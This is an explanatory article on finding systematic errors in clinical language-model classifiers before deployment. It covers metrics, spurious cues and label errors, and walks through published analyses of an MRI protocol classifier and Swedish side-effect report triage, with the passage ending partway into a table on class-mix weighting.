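# Using misclassifications to find systematic errors in clinical language models before deployment

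## Clinical text classifiers and the kinds of error they make

A clinical text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of medical writing, such as an imaging order, a discharge summary or a report of a drug side effect, to one of a fixed set of classes. Hospitals and disease registries can use these programs because clinicians record much of what they know in free text, which is slow to sort by hand. Many current classifiers are language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of writing. Some of their mistakes share a cause, such as a word, page layout or kind of patient that repeatedly leads to the same wrong answer. Error analysis is the search for these shared causes among a model's misclassifications. A misclassification is a case where the predicted class differs from the recorded label, whichever of the two is wrong.

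### From an order to a class

Suppose a physician orders a brain MRI and types, "62-year-old man, lung cancer treated last year, new headaches, one fall. Rule out mets." ("Mets" means metastases, tumours that have spread from a cancer elsewhere.) Before the scan, someone has to choose a protocol, the set of images the machine will take. A radiologist would probably pick the protocol for tumours and metastases, though the hospital also has protocols for stroke and head injury.

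Talebi, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the performance and explainability of fine-tuned BERT models*, built classifiers to choose among ten protocols, using about 88,000 orders from a single centre. One starting point was BERT, a language model pretrained on books, articles and websites by hiding words and having the network predict them. This pretraining teaches a model a good deal of general English but nothing about a hospital's protocols. The team therefore fine-tuned BERT on orders labelled with the protocols that radiologists had assigned, adjusting the network's internal weights to bring its outputs closer to those labels. They used 70% of the orders for training and 20% for choosing settings, and held back 10% for testing.

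Once trained, such a model handles the invented order in a few steps. Software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The network's layers then update each list in the light of the other tokens, so that "fall" ends up with different numbers beside "lung cancer" than beside "ladder". From a summary of the whole text, a last layer computes one raw score per class, a logit. A function with the name softmax converts the logits into positive scores that add up to 1:

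score of class k = exp(logit of k) ÷ sum of exp(logit) over all classes

With logits of 4.0 for the metastasis protocol, 1.3 for stroke and 0.2 for head injury, the exponentials are 54.6, 3.7 and 1.2. Dividing each by their sum gives scores of 0.92, 0.06 and 0.02, so the program returns "metastasis protocol, 0.92". We can treat that score as a 92% chance of being right only if someone has checked that predictions with such scores are correct about 92% of the time.

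Developers can also prompt a model, which means giving it the question in words without changing its weights. Balaji, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Metastasis Extraction From Non–Small Cell Lung Cancer Clinical Notes*, tried both fine-tuning and prompting on the records of lung cancer patients. They fine-tuned GatorTron, a model pretrained on clinical text, to answer whether a patient had metastases. They prompted two larger generative models, MedGemma and Llama 3.1, to answer yes or no, with no examples. Without fine-tuning, GatorTron did no better than chance. A prompted model returns its class as text, so developers who want a score have to extract it from the logits of the possible answer words.

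### Counting right and wrong answers

Errors are easiest to count for a yes-or-no question, such as whether an order calls for the metastasis protocol. In a hypothetical example, a classifier called Model A classifies 1,000 test orders, 200 of which are labeled "metastasis protocol".

| | Label: metastasis protocol | Label: another protocol | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A predicts metastasis protocol** | 160 true positives | 40 false positives | 200 |
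| **Model A predicts another protocol** | 40 false negatives | 760 true negatives | 800 |
| **Total** | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

A true positive is an order that needs the metastasis protocol and gets it, and a true negative is one that neither needs it nor gets it. A false positive is an order that gets the protocol without needing it, so the patient has an unnecessary metastasis scan. A false negative is an order that needs the protocol but doesn't get it. For example, the order for the man with lung cancer goes to the head injury protocol, and his scan may be poorly suited to showing a small tumour.

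Accuracy is the share of all orders that the model gets right, here (160 + 760) ÷ 1,000 = 0.92. It flatters a model when one class is rare. In the hospital data that Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, used to predict death within 30 days of discharge, about 1,830 of 49,832 notes belonged to patients who died. A program that answered "survives" every time would be right on 96% of those notes and would find none of the deaths. Precision and recall look at the positive class instead:

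- Precision = true positives ÷ all positive predictions = 160 ÷ 200 = 0.80.
- Recall = true positives ÷ all positive labels = 160 ÷ 200 = 0.80.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.80.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. Many papers on clinical text report it as their main metric, but it can hide differences in the kinds of error models make. Suppose Model B finds 180 of the 200 metastasis orders, misses 20 and raises 70 false alarms. Its precision is 180 ÷ 250 = 0.72, its recall is 0.90, and its F1 is 0.80, the same as Model A's. But Model B misses half as many patients who needed the scan and sends 30 more patients for a scan they did not need. The two models could even be the same network with different decision thresholds, the scores above which a prediction counts as positive.

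The fine-tuned GatorTron of Balaji and colleagues had the same F1 for identifying brain metastases, 0.50, on 115 patients and on 644 separate radiology notes, but its errors differed. Among the patients, precision and recall were both 0.50, so the model missed half of those with recorded brain metastases. On the notes, recall was 0.83 and precision 0.35, so it found most of the positive notes, but about two in three of the notes it flagged were false positives.

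Which pattern is preferable depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which F1 doesn't take into account. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, assessed 32 measures against two requirements: that correct probabilities should get the best expected score, and that a measure should either be purely statistical or properly weigh the harms of the two kinds of error. F1 was the only measure that met neither. They illustrate proper weighing with surgery for ovarian tumours, where extensive surgery is commonly recommended once the estimated probability of cancer reaches 10%. That threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one on a malignant tumour.

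Better weighting would still not show whether a model's errors follow a pattern. A Model C could have exactly the same table as Model A. Model A's 40 missed orders have nothing in common; one contains a typing error, for example, and another a rare abbreviation. Model C's 40 missed orders all mention a fall, and the model assigned all of them to the head injury protocol. Any formula built from the four counts would give both models the same score, because they differ only in which patients make up the counts.

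### Random and systematic error

Model C's errors are systematic, meaning that they recur because of a shared, identifiable cause, while Model A's are scattered, or random. A systematic error can be called a failure mode when it has a name, a triggering condition and a predictable wrong output. Model C's might be "fall mentioned in a cancer patient, head injury protocol assigned". Failure modes in real models look similar. In *Large Language Models Accurately Identify People Who Inject Drugs*, a clinician reviewed every false positive and false negative that the best model produced on hospital discharge summaries. The error categories included confusing past with current drug use and attributing another person's drug use to the patient.

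Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, show a way to separate the two kinds of error, though with medical images rather than text. For each combination of dataset and network design, they trained 50 copies that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. Nearly all the copies were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy, but the share of images on which they disagreed ranged from 1.2% in one set of blood cell pictures to 50% in one set of breast ultrasounds. For those patients, the diagnosis depended on the random starting weights. Other images were misclassified by every copy. An error that appears in all 50 copies is unlikely to be due to chance and suggests a problem in the data or design they share. The cause may be a misleading pattern or a wrong label, and the error's persistence alone does not show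 which.

One frequent cause of error is a spurious cue, a word or text pattern that often occurs with a class in the data but is not a clinical reason for assigning it. For instance, a mention of alcohol is not evidence that a patient takes drugs. In *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a version of Llama 3.1 classify drug use from social history notes. Among patients with no recorded drug use, the model wrongly reported drug use in 66% of cases where the notes documented drinking, compared with 29% where they did not. Deleting the mentions of alcohol lowered the 66% to 55%, so the words caused part of the excess, and other features of the same notes presumably caused the rest.

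A cue can be as small as one word. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) changed only the patient's gender in the input for 16 diseases, such as diabetes and hypertension, for which gender should not affect the answer. The prediction changed in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease.

Shortcut learning is a model's reliance on spurious cues that work on its training data but fail elsewhere. If one hospital's palliative care team always writes its notes on a form with a dashed line across the top, a model can learn to predict death from the dashes, and will lose that cue at a hospital that uses a different form. Mu and Chen list templates, section headers, separators and repeated boilerplate among the patterns that can act as shortcuts. Such cues may also hurt performance at the hospital the training data came from. Mu and Chen found that blocking internal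 features of a model that corresponded to formatting artefacts raised its scores on notes from the same hospital, while blocking an equal number of features related to mortality lowered them.

Some misclassifications result from label errors, which are recorded labels that a careful expert would call wrong, as when a cancer registry lists no metastases for a patient whose biopsy confirmed them. Label errors can account for a large share of misclassifications. In the lung cancer work, MedGemma disagreed with the registry on 23 of 116 test patients. Balaji and colleagues reviewed the notes and judged the model correct in nine of those cases and clearly wrong in two. The remaining 12 came from unclear wording or from notes that lacked the relevant information.

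Unclear wording makes labels ambiguous, so that competent experts disagree or more than one class is acceptable. For example, one reader might label "Brain metastasis cannot be ruled out" as positive, while another would wait for the biopsy. Ambiguity may be the most common source of error in imaging orders, since Talebi and colleagues attributed 52% of their model's errors to complex or broad orders for which several protocols might be valid.

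Ambiguous text can also cause systematic errors. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information*, a paper on Japanese primary care notes, traces many errors to lists of symptoms with a single negation at the end, such as "Diarrhea, nausea negative." These errors share an easily identified cause, but human experts would also struggle to agree on whether that patient has diarrhoea. Retraining the model would not help much until somebody decides how such lists should be labelled.

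To find which cue led to an error, analysts often start with attributions, which measure how much each word pushed the model towards or away from a class. If "fall" has a large positive attribution for the head injury protocol and "lung cancer" has hardly any, the analyst can suspect that "fall" led to the error. In an example from radiology, ClinicalBERT, a BERT model further trained on clinical text, made 44 wrong predictions with scores of 0.9 or more when detecting reports that confuse left and right. *Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies* lists the five words with the highest attributions for each of these errors, and counts only 103 of the 220 words as relevant to the task.

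### Why errors need study before clinical use

A model's average accuracy over all patients can improve while its accuracy for some of them falls. Models that are more accurate in the setting where they were trained are usually more accurate in a new setting too, and many researchers took this as a sign that spurious cues are rare in practice. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched data from new settings for groups of cases where higher accuracy in the original setting went with lower accuracy in the new one, and found some that contained more than half of the standard test set.

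MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that some of the best chest X-ray models from one hospital were the worst for up to 75% of patients at another, though their average performance there still looked good. The method looks for the groups on which models do worst, so the figure shows that an average can hide such failures, but not how often a hospital should expect them. The evidence comes from images and hate speech rather than clinical notes, but averages work the same way for text.

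Scale is the other reason. The centre that Talebi and colleagues studied supplied 119,093 orders from about three years, a little over 3,000 a month. A failure mode that affects one order in a hundred would misclassify about 30 orders there every month, all in the same direction, for as long as the model stayed in use. A radiologist who misreads one order may well read the next correctly, but a fixed model repeats its error whenever the trigger recurs. Before deployment, analysts can look for such triggers in labelled test cases without affecting any patient's scan.

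To find systematic errors, analysts run the model on labelled cases that were not in its training data, collect every misclassification, and have clinicians check the labels. For the errors that remain, they compute attributions and look for recurring words, formats or patient groups. A recurring pattern may not explain the errors, so they test it with counterfactual edits, which change one cue in a text without changing the correct label, and check whether the prediction changes. They then repair the model or restrict its use, and test it again on new cases. They record their findings in a hazard log, the record in a safety review of each possible harm, its cause, its estimated risk and its control.

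## Two published error analyses from start to finish

Talebi and colleagues sorted the errors of their MRI protocol classifier into four groups and looked for causes in the wording of the orders. Researchers at the Swedish Medical Products Agency tried something similar with reports of drug side effects and found that many recorded labels did not fit the text. Together, the studies cover most of the steps from a trained classifier to a list of suspected causes. Neither team removed a suspected cue from the text to see whether the predictions changed, or tried a fix, so the causes they propose still need confirming.

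### MRI orders at Stanford

The orders are from Stanford University, from June 2018 to July 2021. Each record contains the physician's reason for the exam, the patient's age and gender, and the protocol that a radiologist chose in routine work. The team left out spine scans, where the protocol mostly follows from the part of the spine named in the order. They also left out "routine brain", the hospital's default protocol, because it suits so many indications. They then kept only the ten most common remaining protocols, which gave them 88,052 orders.

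Two classes make up 64% of those orders: stroke, and a combined class for masses, metastases and infections. To balance the data, the team repeated orders from the other eight classes until all ten were about equally common. Copying orders before dividing them into training and test sets can inflate a model's score, because copies of the same order can land in both sets and the model is then tested on orders it was trained on. In the journal article, Talebi and colleagues report that they removed duplicates and divided the data before copying. *Exploring the Performance and Explainability of BERT for Medical Image Protocol Assignment*, the April 2023 preprint by Talebi, Tong and Mofrad, describes the copying before the division and does not mention duplicates. BERT's F1 is the same in both versions for every protocol, so the preprint may just have the steps out of order.

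BERT and RoBERTa, a variant pretrained on more text, both reached a weighted average F1 of 0.89. ClinicalBERT reached 0.91, and BioBERT, further pretrained on biomedical literature, reached 0.92. The best of the older methods, a small neural network, reached 0.85.

The team also compared BioBERT with neuroradiologists. The team's counts for the ten protocols add up to 303 errors by BioBERT and 113 by the neuroradiologists on 4,095 orders, or accuracies of 93% and 97%. The two did equally well on seizures and on moyamoya disease, a rare narrowing of the brain's arteries, and the neuroradiologists did better on everything else. On orders for the eye sockets, sinuses and face, BioBERT made 60 errors and the neuroradiologists made 15.

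Talebi and colleagues describe their models as near human level, but BioBERT made 2.7 times as many errors as the neuroradiologists. The gap would probably be wider in practice. BioBERT was wrong on about one in ten of the stroke and mass orders, which make up only 23% of the 4,095 orders. When each class is weighted by its share of the 88,052 orders, the model's accuracy falls to about 91%, while the neuroradiologists' stays at 97%.

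The error analysis covers plain BERT, the weaker model. BioBERT's errors may well be different. On skull base orders, for example, BioBERT's F1 was 0.96 and BERT's was 0.82.

### The words behind BERT's choices

The team measured each word's influence with integrated gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a path from an uninformative input to the real order. They checked the attributions with an erasure test, deleting the top-ranked or bottom-ranked word from each order and scoring the model again. F1 fell from 0.89 to 0.62 without the top-ranked word, but only to 0.86 without the bottom-ranked word.

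Talebi and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the attributions are valid. It is good evidence that BERT depends on the words with high attributions, but it doesn't show whether BERT should depend on them. Physicians often write these orders as a few keywords, and a radiologist who received a seizure order without the word "seizure" might also make a mistake. If BERT relied on a clinically meaningless word, deleting that word could lower F1 just as much.

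To assess BERT's word attributions clinically, the team compared them with a radiologist's judgement. For each protocol, the team averaged each word's attribution over all the orders, dropped words that occurred in fewer than three orders, and listed the five with the highest averages. A radiologist scored the words for the same protocol as strong (1), slight (0.5) or neutral (0) influences on their own choice. The two lists overlapped on obvious terms such as "seizure" and "epilepsy". BERT gave little weight to "hippocampus" and "temporal lobe", brain regions the radiologist considered important for seizures, and to "cva", an abbreviation for stroke.

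BERT also associated "rule" and "date" with the tumour protocol, which Talebi and colleagues attributed to bias. "Rule" presumably comes from "rule out", which physicians can write before almost any suspected diagnosis. If the phrase happens to be more common in tumour orders, "rule" is a spurious cue.

However, the evidence that either word caused an error is weak. The averages cover all orders for a protocol, including those that BERT classified correctly, and Talebi and colleagues do not connect "rule" or "date" with any particular misclassification. A word with a high average attribution may cause no error if the clinical words around it outweigh it. A stronger case would start from stroke or seizure orders containing "rule out" that BERT had assigned to the tumour protocol.

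### Four groups of errors

The team read the misclassified orders alongside their attributions and sorted the errors into four groups. Both versions of the study report the same share of errors in each group.

| Group | Share of errors | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Several plausible protocols | 52% | The order raises several clinical questions, covers several regions or describes a complex history |
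| Age-related | 15% | The model did not take the patient's age into account |
| Ambiguous text | 5% | The wording is rare, cryptic or unclear |
| Flagrant | 28% | The prediction is wrong, or the ranking of words makes no sense for it |

Talebi and colleagues attribute the 52% to the model's difficulty with the hierarchy of protocols, meaning which clinical question should take priority. Their example is a patient with sudden neurological symptoms after the removal of a brain tumour, for whom both the stroke and the tumour protocol could be useful. But part of the 52% may be label ambiguity, because where several protocols are valid, the recorded one is one radiologist's choice, and BERT's may also be acceptable. The team acknowledges as a limitation that many radiologists with different levels of experience assigned the labels.

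The age-related group is described in two ways, as two problems that need different fixes. One passage describes the 15% as cases where the model failed to consider age, for instance in choosing a protocol for bleeding inside the skull. A little later, the same 15% are described as cases where the model captured only part of the important text, perhaps because of biased data or too few examples.

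Talebi and colleagues also do not say whether they added the age field to BERT's input text. If they did not, BERT could use a patient's age only when the physician had typed it into the reason for the exam, and the obvious fix would be to add the field.

One of their printed examples shows that the groups can overlap. The order mentions seizures and possible swelling on an earlier CT scan. BERT predicted the seizure protocol, but the label was the tumour protocol. The team points out that BERT did not account for the patient's age, which matters because seizures after 50 often come from tumours. They add that the seizure protocol was plausible, so the same order could equally go into the 52%.

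The flagrant group is the most likely to contain spurious cues, because it includes orders where BERT relied on words that made no sense for the protocol. But its definition also includes any wrong prediction, which describes every error in the table, so the group seems to hold whatever did not fit elsewhere. The team does not name any word or condition that recurs in the group, so these errors could be systematic or scattered.

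The precision of the percentages is also unclear. The test set, a tenth of the data, would have contained several hundred errors, but Talebi and colleagues do not state how many they sorted. With a sample of 100, chance alone could move the 52% by about ten percentage points either way. According to the contributions listed in their preprint, Elizabeth Tong, the radiologist who had prepared the dataset, also evaluated the errors. Independent sorting by a second radiologist would have shown whether the two formed the same groups.

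### Later evidence from protocol assignment

Later studies make it more likely that label ambiguity accounts for much of the 52%. *Automated MRI protocoling in neuroradiology in the era of large language models* (Reiner, Chelbi et al., 2025) compared four radiologists' choices among 63 protocols for 100 patients in Berlin with those of an experienced neuroradiologist. The radiologists matched the neuroradiologist on 79% to 83% of the imaging sequences. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was between 0.56 and 0.67. The two radiologists in their first year of training did about as well as the two with seven years' experience, so inexperience is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement, though four radiologists is a small sample.

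A study of chest CT shows how such disagreement distorts a count of model errors. Hosseini, Pouromidi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Chest CT Protocol Selection via Large Language Model Derived Text Embeddings*, formed a consensus from four radiologists' independent protocol choices for 300 requests. The protocol from routine work matched the consensus in 250 cases, and the model's choice matched it in 241. In 51 cases only one of the two matched, and in 21 of those (41%) it was the model's choice. Scoring the model against the routine protocols would have counted all 51 as model errors, including the 21 in which it matched the consensus. The 41% may not hold for brain MRI, especially since the 300 requests included extra cases of rare protocols.

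Some of the disagreement in Toronto was systematic. Whenever the hospital had used either of two protocols, one for lung cancer and one for masses in the middle of the chest, all four readers chose a different protocol. A model trained on that hospital's records would learn to assign those two protocols, and a test against the same records would count those assignments as correct.

In *Efficacy of Fine-Tuned Large Language Model in CT Protocol Assignment*, Kanemaru, Yasaka and colleagues (2025) allowed for ambiguity when they built their test set. Two radiologists labeled 941 Japanese CT requests, a senior colleague settled disagreements, and the team accepted two protocols as correct in 55 cases. They then graded errors by clinical effect. Their fine-tuned BERT model made 62 errors on 800 of the requests; 22 would have made little difference to the patient, and 40 would have noticeably compromised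 the examination. Talebi and colleagues' percentages do not separate harmless errors from harmful ones in this way. Whether a protocol was optimal or merely acceptable often depended on the hospital's own rules.

Even with those allowances, the Japanese model and radiologists in training both had trouble with requests that raised several clinical questions. The difficulty that Talebi and colleagues describe is therefore probably real, though smaller than one would infer from the 52% figure. Kanemaru and colleagues included age in the input and do not describe it as a cause of error. This fits the idea that the Stanford BERT model lacked that information, but the two studies also differ in scanner, language and protocols.

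Dropping "routine brain" from the Stanford data looks like a more serious limitation given the results of the Berlin study. Reiner and colleagues gave two generative models the hospital's protocol guidelines through a search step that retrieved four protocols for each patient. The most common retrieval error was returning a protocol for a specific disease when a vague question needed a general one. This accounted for 10 of 22 retrieval errors with Llama 3.1 and 8 of 19 with GPT-4o. Most errors of this kind could not have appeared in the Stanford test set, because it contained no orders for the default protocol.

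An example from Kanemaru and colleagues suggests that such an error could change a radiologist's decision. The request was to check a 46-year-old with suspected reactive arthritis for blood clots and other sources of inflammation. The correct choice was the routine protocol, but the model proposed a scan of the lung arteries. A radiologist in training had chosen the routine protocol unaided but switched to the lung scan after seeing the model's suggestion.

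Other teams have set labels separately from routine care. In *Automated Protocol Suggestions for Cranial MRI Examinations Using Locally Fine-tuned BERT Models*, Boschenriedter, Rubbert and colleagues (2025) had one neuroradiologist label 410 German referrals without regard to the scan the patient received. This makes the labels more consistent, although they still reflect one person's judgement. Their best model was right on 81% of referrals but found only 53% of those for epilepsy, a class with nine examples. None of these four studies computed word attributions, so they aren't evidence for or against the suspicion about "rule" and "date".

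### Swedish reports of side effects

Medicines agencies collect reports of suspected side effects from patients and health workers. A reaction counts as serious if it causes death, threatens life, leads to or prolongs a hospital stay, or results in lasting disability or a birth defect. At the Swedish Medical Products Agency, the person reporting indicates whether the reaction was serious, and staff use the answer to decide which reports to process first. Some people answer wrongly, which can delay the processing of a serious report. Dürlich, Bergman and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability for NLP in Pharmacovigilance*, trained classifiers to judge seriousness from the free text alone.

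The team fine-tuned four Swedish models on 11,988 reports from 2017 to 2020. KB-BERT had been pretrained on general Swedish text, SweDeClin-BERT on clinical records as well, and AER-BERT on older side-effect reports. The fourth, GPT-SW3, is a small generative model to which the team added a classification layer. On 3,443 reports from 2021, all four were 81% to 83% accurate, but their recall for serious reports ranged from 0.51 to 0.65. Even GPT-SW3, which had the highest recall, missed about a third of the reports labeled "serious".

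The team first asked whether models trained on the same reports rely on the same words. They used integrated gradients and a related method, expected gradients, which compares each report with many real reports instead of one uninformative text. For each model and method, they ranked all the words in 2,997 further reports by average attribution. They then compared the rankings with Kendall's tau:

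tau = (word pairs ranked in the same order − word pairs ranked in opposite orders) ÷ all word pairs

Tau is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. With integrated gradients, tau between models ranged from 0.22 to 0.34. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.34 means that two models rank 67% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. With expected gradients, tau was only 0.07 to 0.10, which means that two models ranked about 54% to 55% of pairs in the same order.

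Most words have little to do with seriousness, and their order is close to arbitrary. When the team limited the comparison to the 220 words matching the agency's list of warning terms, such as those for death or epilepsy, agreement under integrated gradients rose to between 0.35 and 0.49. The models agree more on the medically important words, but still only moderately.

To help separate differences between models from noise in the methods, the team trained KB-BERT ten times with different random seeds and compared the resulting rankings. With integrated gradients, average agreement was 0.65 between these copies and 0.28 between different models, which suggests that the models do weigh words differently. With expected gradients, even copies of the same model agreed at only 0.17, so low agreement between models under that method is weak evidence of any difference. Because a cue found in one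 model may not matter in another, analysts need to take attributions from the model that the hospital or agency intends to use.

### Errors that were partly label errors

Dürlich and colleagues found few words with unusual attributions in the misclassified reports and began to suspect the labels. Expert assessors had assigned the labels, but a European guideline tells assessors not to downgrade a report that the reporter has marked as serious, even if they find nothing serious in it. A report of a mild rash could therefore be labeled "serious" in the training data because the patient had marked it as serious.

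As a check, one assessor relabelled the 345 reports that both GPT-SW3 and SweDeClin-BERT had misclassified, using the same text the models had received.

| Original error | Reports | New label: serious | New label: non-serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| False negative (original label: serious) | 277 | 33% | 65% |
| False positive (original label: non-serious) | 68 | 44% | 53% |

The assessor found the few remaining reports unclear. Dürlich and colleagues write that more than half of the labels changed in each group, but their chart, the source of these percentages, shows a change of 44% among false positives. According to the chart, about 210 of the 345 labels changed, so the assessor came to agree with the models on roughly three out of five shared errors.

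The rule against downgrading can explain why so many false negatives turned out to be non-serious, but not why about 30 false positives became serious, because it only keeps reports in the serious class. Dürlich and colleagues suggest that missing context played a part, since the full report has other fields and sometimes attachments. An original label may therefore have been right about the patient even where the text alone did not support it. The relabelling covered only errors, so it does not show how often a model's output matched a wrong label and was scored as correct.

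### Form headings and consumer reports

With the new labels, the team searched for words whose attributions differed most between correct and wrong predictions, and read about 130 reports containing those words for each model. Most of the words had no obvious systematic effect, but the team noticed text that came from the reporting form. The form has several free-text fields, and the agency's system joins them into one text with a heading or a standard phrase for each. Nearly all of these phrases occur only in reports from consumers, who wrote 47% of the training reports.

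| Phrase from the form | Occurrences in training data | Share from consumers | Usual attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reaction after medication | 5,173 | 99.7% | Towards non-serious |
| Reaction not treated | 3,853 | 99.8% | Towards non-serious |
| Other causes of adverse reaction | 3,433 | 99.7% | Near zero |
| Additional information | 2,123 | 99.1% | Near zero |
| Other information | 1,903 | 0.1% | Near zero |

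The attributions only partly support the hypothesis that the models use headings to identify consumer reports and lean towards "non-serious" for all of them. "Other causes of adverse reaction" marks a consumer report just as reliably as "first reaction after medication", yet its attributions cluster around zero. "Reaction not treated" also has clinical content, because a reaction that needed no treatment is less likely to be serious. Of the phrases in the table, "first reaction after medication" is the best candidate for a spurious cue. The phrases generally looked more neutral under expected gradients, which is another reason for caution.

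The team also found that words for time, such as "after", "day" and "sometimes", tended to push both models towards "non-serious". They interpret these words as typical of how consumers tell a story, whereas health workers write shorter reports with more medical terms. The counts support this for only some of the words. Consumers' reports are longer and, based on average lengths, make up about 59% of the training text. If both groups used a word at the same rate, about 59% of its occurrences would therefore be in consumer reports. "Sometimes" is well above that at 89%, but "after" is barely above it at 63%, and "minute" is below it at 47%.

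Because of these observations, Dürlich and colleagues scored the two groups separately. For all four models, recall was more than 20% lower on consumer reports than on reports from health workers, and precision was 10% to 20% lower. The classifiers would therefore leave serious reports from consumers waiting more often than those from health workers, which is the delay the agency wanted to reduce.

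Label errors could produce such a gap. If consumers tick "serious" too readily and assessors are not allowed to downgrade their reports, many consumer reports will be labelled "serious" although their text describes nothing serious. A model that classifies the text correctly will then appear to miss serious reports. The team therefore recalculated the scores with the corrected labels. All the scores rose, but the gap remained. Label errors are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but they could still explain part of it, because the corrections covered only the reports that GPT-SW3 and SweDeClin-BERT had both misclassified.

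### Established findings and open suspicions

The Swedish study has stronger evidence for its account of the labels. One assessor read all 345 shared errors afresh, and the no-downgrading rule provides a specific explanation for many of the changes. At Stanford, label ambiguity is an inference from the wording of the 52% group and from later studies at other hospitals. Talebi and colleagues could have tested it by asking a second radiologist whether BERT's choice was acceptable for each order, without revealing which protocol was BERT's and which was recorded.

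Both studies give reason to suspect spurious cues, but neither confirms that one caused an error. The erasure test shows that BERT depends on a small number of words per order, and the Swedish attributions show that certain form phrases usually count towards "non-serious". It remains unknown whether "rule" has ever led BERT to assign a stroke patient the tumour protocol, or whether a form heading has ever led the Swedish model to classify a serious reaction as non-serious. Dürlich and colleagues came closer to finding out because they compared correct with wrong predictions and then read the reports, while Talebi and colleagues' word lists combine correct and wrong predictions.

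The most useful result for a safety review is the gap in recall between reports from consumers and those from health workers. It is based on counts of missed reports, so it holds even if the attributions are misleading. The agency could respond immediately by having assessors read all consumer reports themselves. Fixing the models would require knowing what causes the gap. The headings are easy to test first, because the team could delete them from the 2,997 reports, rerun the models and check whether recall for consumer reports rises.

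## Collecting the errors and checking their labels

An analyst can study only the errors the model makes on the test data. The Stanford and Swedish teams each tested their model on records from the institution that supplied its training data. This is common practice, but a model can do well on such records for the wrong reasons, leaving few errors to study.

### Test data that differ from the training data

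At a minimum, no patient should appear in both the training and the test data. Clinicians often copy text from one note to the next, so a model could recognize a patient's wording from training and repeat the label it saw there. The same problem can arise if a physician phrases every examination request in much the same way. Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Estimating Priority Levels in Ultrasound Examination Waitlists*, trained models to rank ultrasound requests at Keio University Hospital in Tokyo by urgency. To guard against this problem, they put all of a referring doctor's requests in either the training set or the test set.

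Testing on data from a later period also exposes a classifier to whatever has changed since, such as new drugs, forms and staff. In *BERT based natural language processing for triage of adverse drug reaction reports*, Bergman, Dürlich and colleagues (2023) developed classifiers on Swedish side-effect reports from 2017 to 2020 and tested them on reports from the first half of 2021. Their best model had an F1 of 0.72 on the later reports, against an average of 0.76 on random splits of the earlier ones. But they excluded all reports about Covid-19 vaccines, which had begun to arrive in large numbers, because assessors were handling the serious ones first and this distorted the balance of classes. A classifier in use at the agency would have received those reports too, and the test does not show how it would have handled them.

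A second hospital usually provides the hardest test, because its templates, abbreviations, patients and labelling habits may all differ. In *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language*, by Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2026), clinicians labelled short excerpts from clinical notes around words such as "angry", "pleasant" and "unwilling" as stigmatizing, privileging (favourable to the patient) or neutral. The team fine-tuned GatorTron on obstetric and gynaecological notes from Mount Sinai in New York. It reached an F1 of 0.957 on test excerpts from the same source, but 0.660 on 275 excerpts from MIMIC-IV, a research database of records from a Boston hospital.

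Landi and colleagues report this as a 44% drop, but the two scores give a relative drop of 31%. In the opposite direction, from Boston to New York, F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.71, which they correctly report as 11%. The difference between the two directions is therefore smaller than they suggest, and it is also uncertain because the Boston test set for the second comparison had only about 55 excerpts.

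The cause of the larger drop is hard to isolate because several things changed at once. The Boston notes came from many specialties, and Landi and colleagues think specialty mattered more than hospital, partly because many errors were in psychiatric text. They acknowledge that confirming this would require notes from other specialties at Mount Sinai. Their sampling also changed. They drew the New York excerpts at random, so common keywords dominated, but took five Boston excerpts for each of 55 keywords, which gave rare keywords much more weight. Thirteen of the 55 did not occur in the New York excerpts.

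### Why a working shortcut leaves no errors

In the New York excerpts, "angry" was always stigmatizing. If a model learned to answer "stigmatizing" whenever the word occurred, none of its misclassifications on test excerpts from those notes would involve "angry". In the Boston excerpts, "angry" was sometimes neutral, and the model often got those cases wrong. The reverse happened with "believes", which was always neutral in New York but sometimes stigmatizing in Boston.

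A spurious cue causes an error only when it suggests the wrong label. Suppose 100 test orders mention a fall and the head injury protocol is right for 98 of them. A model that relies entirely on "fall" makes two errors, too few to reveal a pattern. At another hospital, where a geriatric clinic records every past fall, the protocol might be right for only 60 of 100 such orders, and the same model would make 40 errors.

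The main limit of studying misclassifications is that they don't reveal a shortcut that also works on the test data, however carefully the analyst reads them. The analyst needs data in which the cue doesn't reliably predict the label. A team without access to a second hospital can hold out all the notes from one ward, clinic or template during training and test on those, but the shortcut will remain hidden if it works there too.

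The analyst should also collect correct predictions as controls, to check whether a phrase is more common in the errors. If "rule out" appears in 40% of the errors and 39% of the correctly classified orders, it probably has nothing to do with the errors.

It is useful to compare each error with two kinds of control. If the model assigned a tumour order to the head injury protocol, one control would be a tumour order it classified correctly, and the other would be a real head injury order. The first may show what was unusual about the misclassified text, and the second may show which of its words resemble those in a head injury order. Correct predictions can also reveal a shortcut directly, if the analyst finds that the model classified an order correctly because of a clinically irrelevant word.

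### Adjusting for the mix of classes

Test sets often contain the classes in different proportions from clinical practice, which changes both the error rate and the kinds of error that seem most common. The 4,095 orders on which Talebi and colleagues compared BioBERT with neuroradiologists included about a tenth of the orders for each of the eight smaller protocols, but only 1% to 2% of those for the two largest. The weighting that lowers BioBERT's accuracy from 93% to about 91% multiplies each protocol's error rate by its share of the hospital's orders and adds up the results:

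natural error rate = sum over classes of (natural share of class × error rate within class)

| Protocol | Test orders | Errors | Error rate | Natural share | Expected errors per 1,000 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
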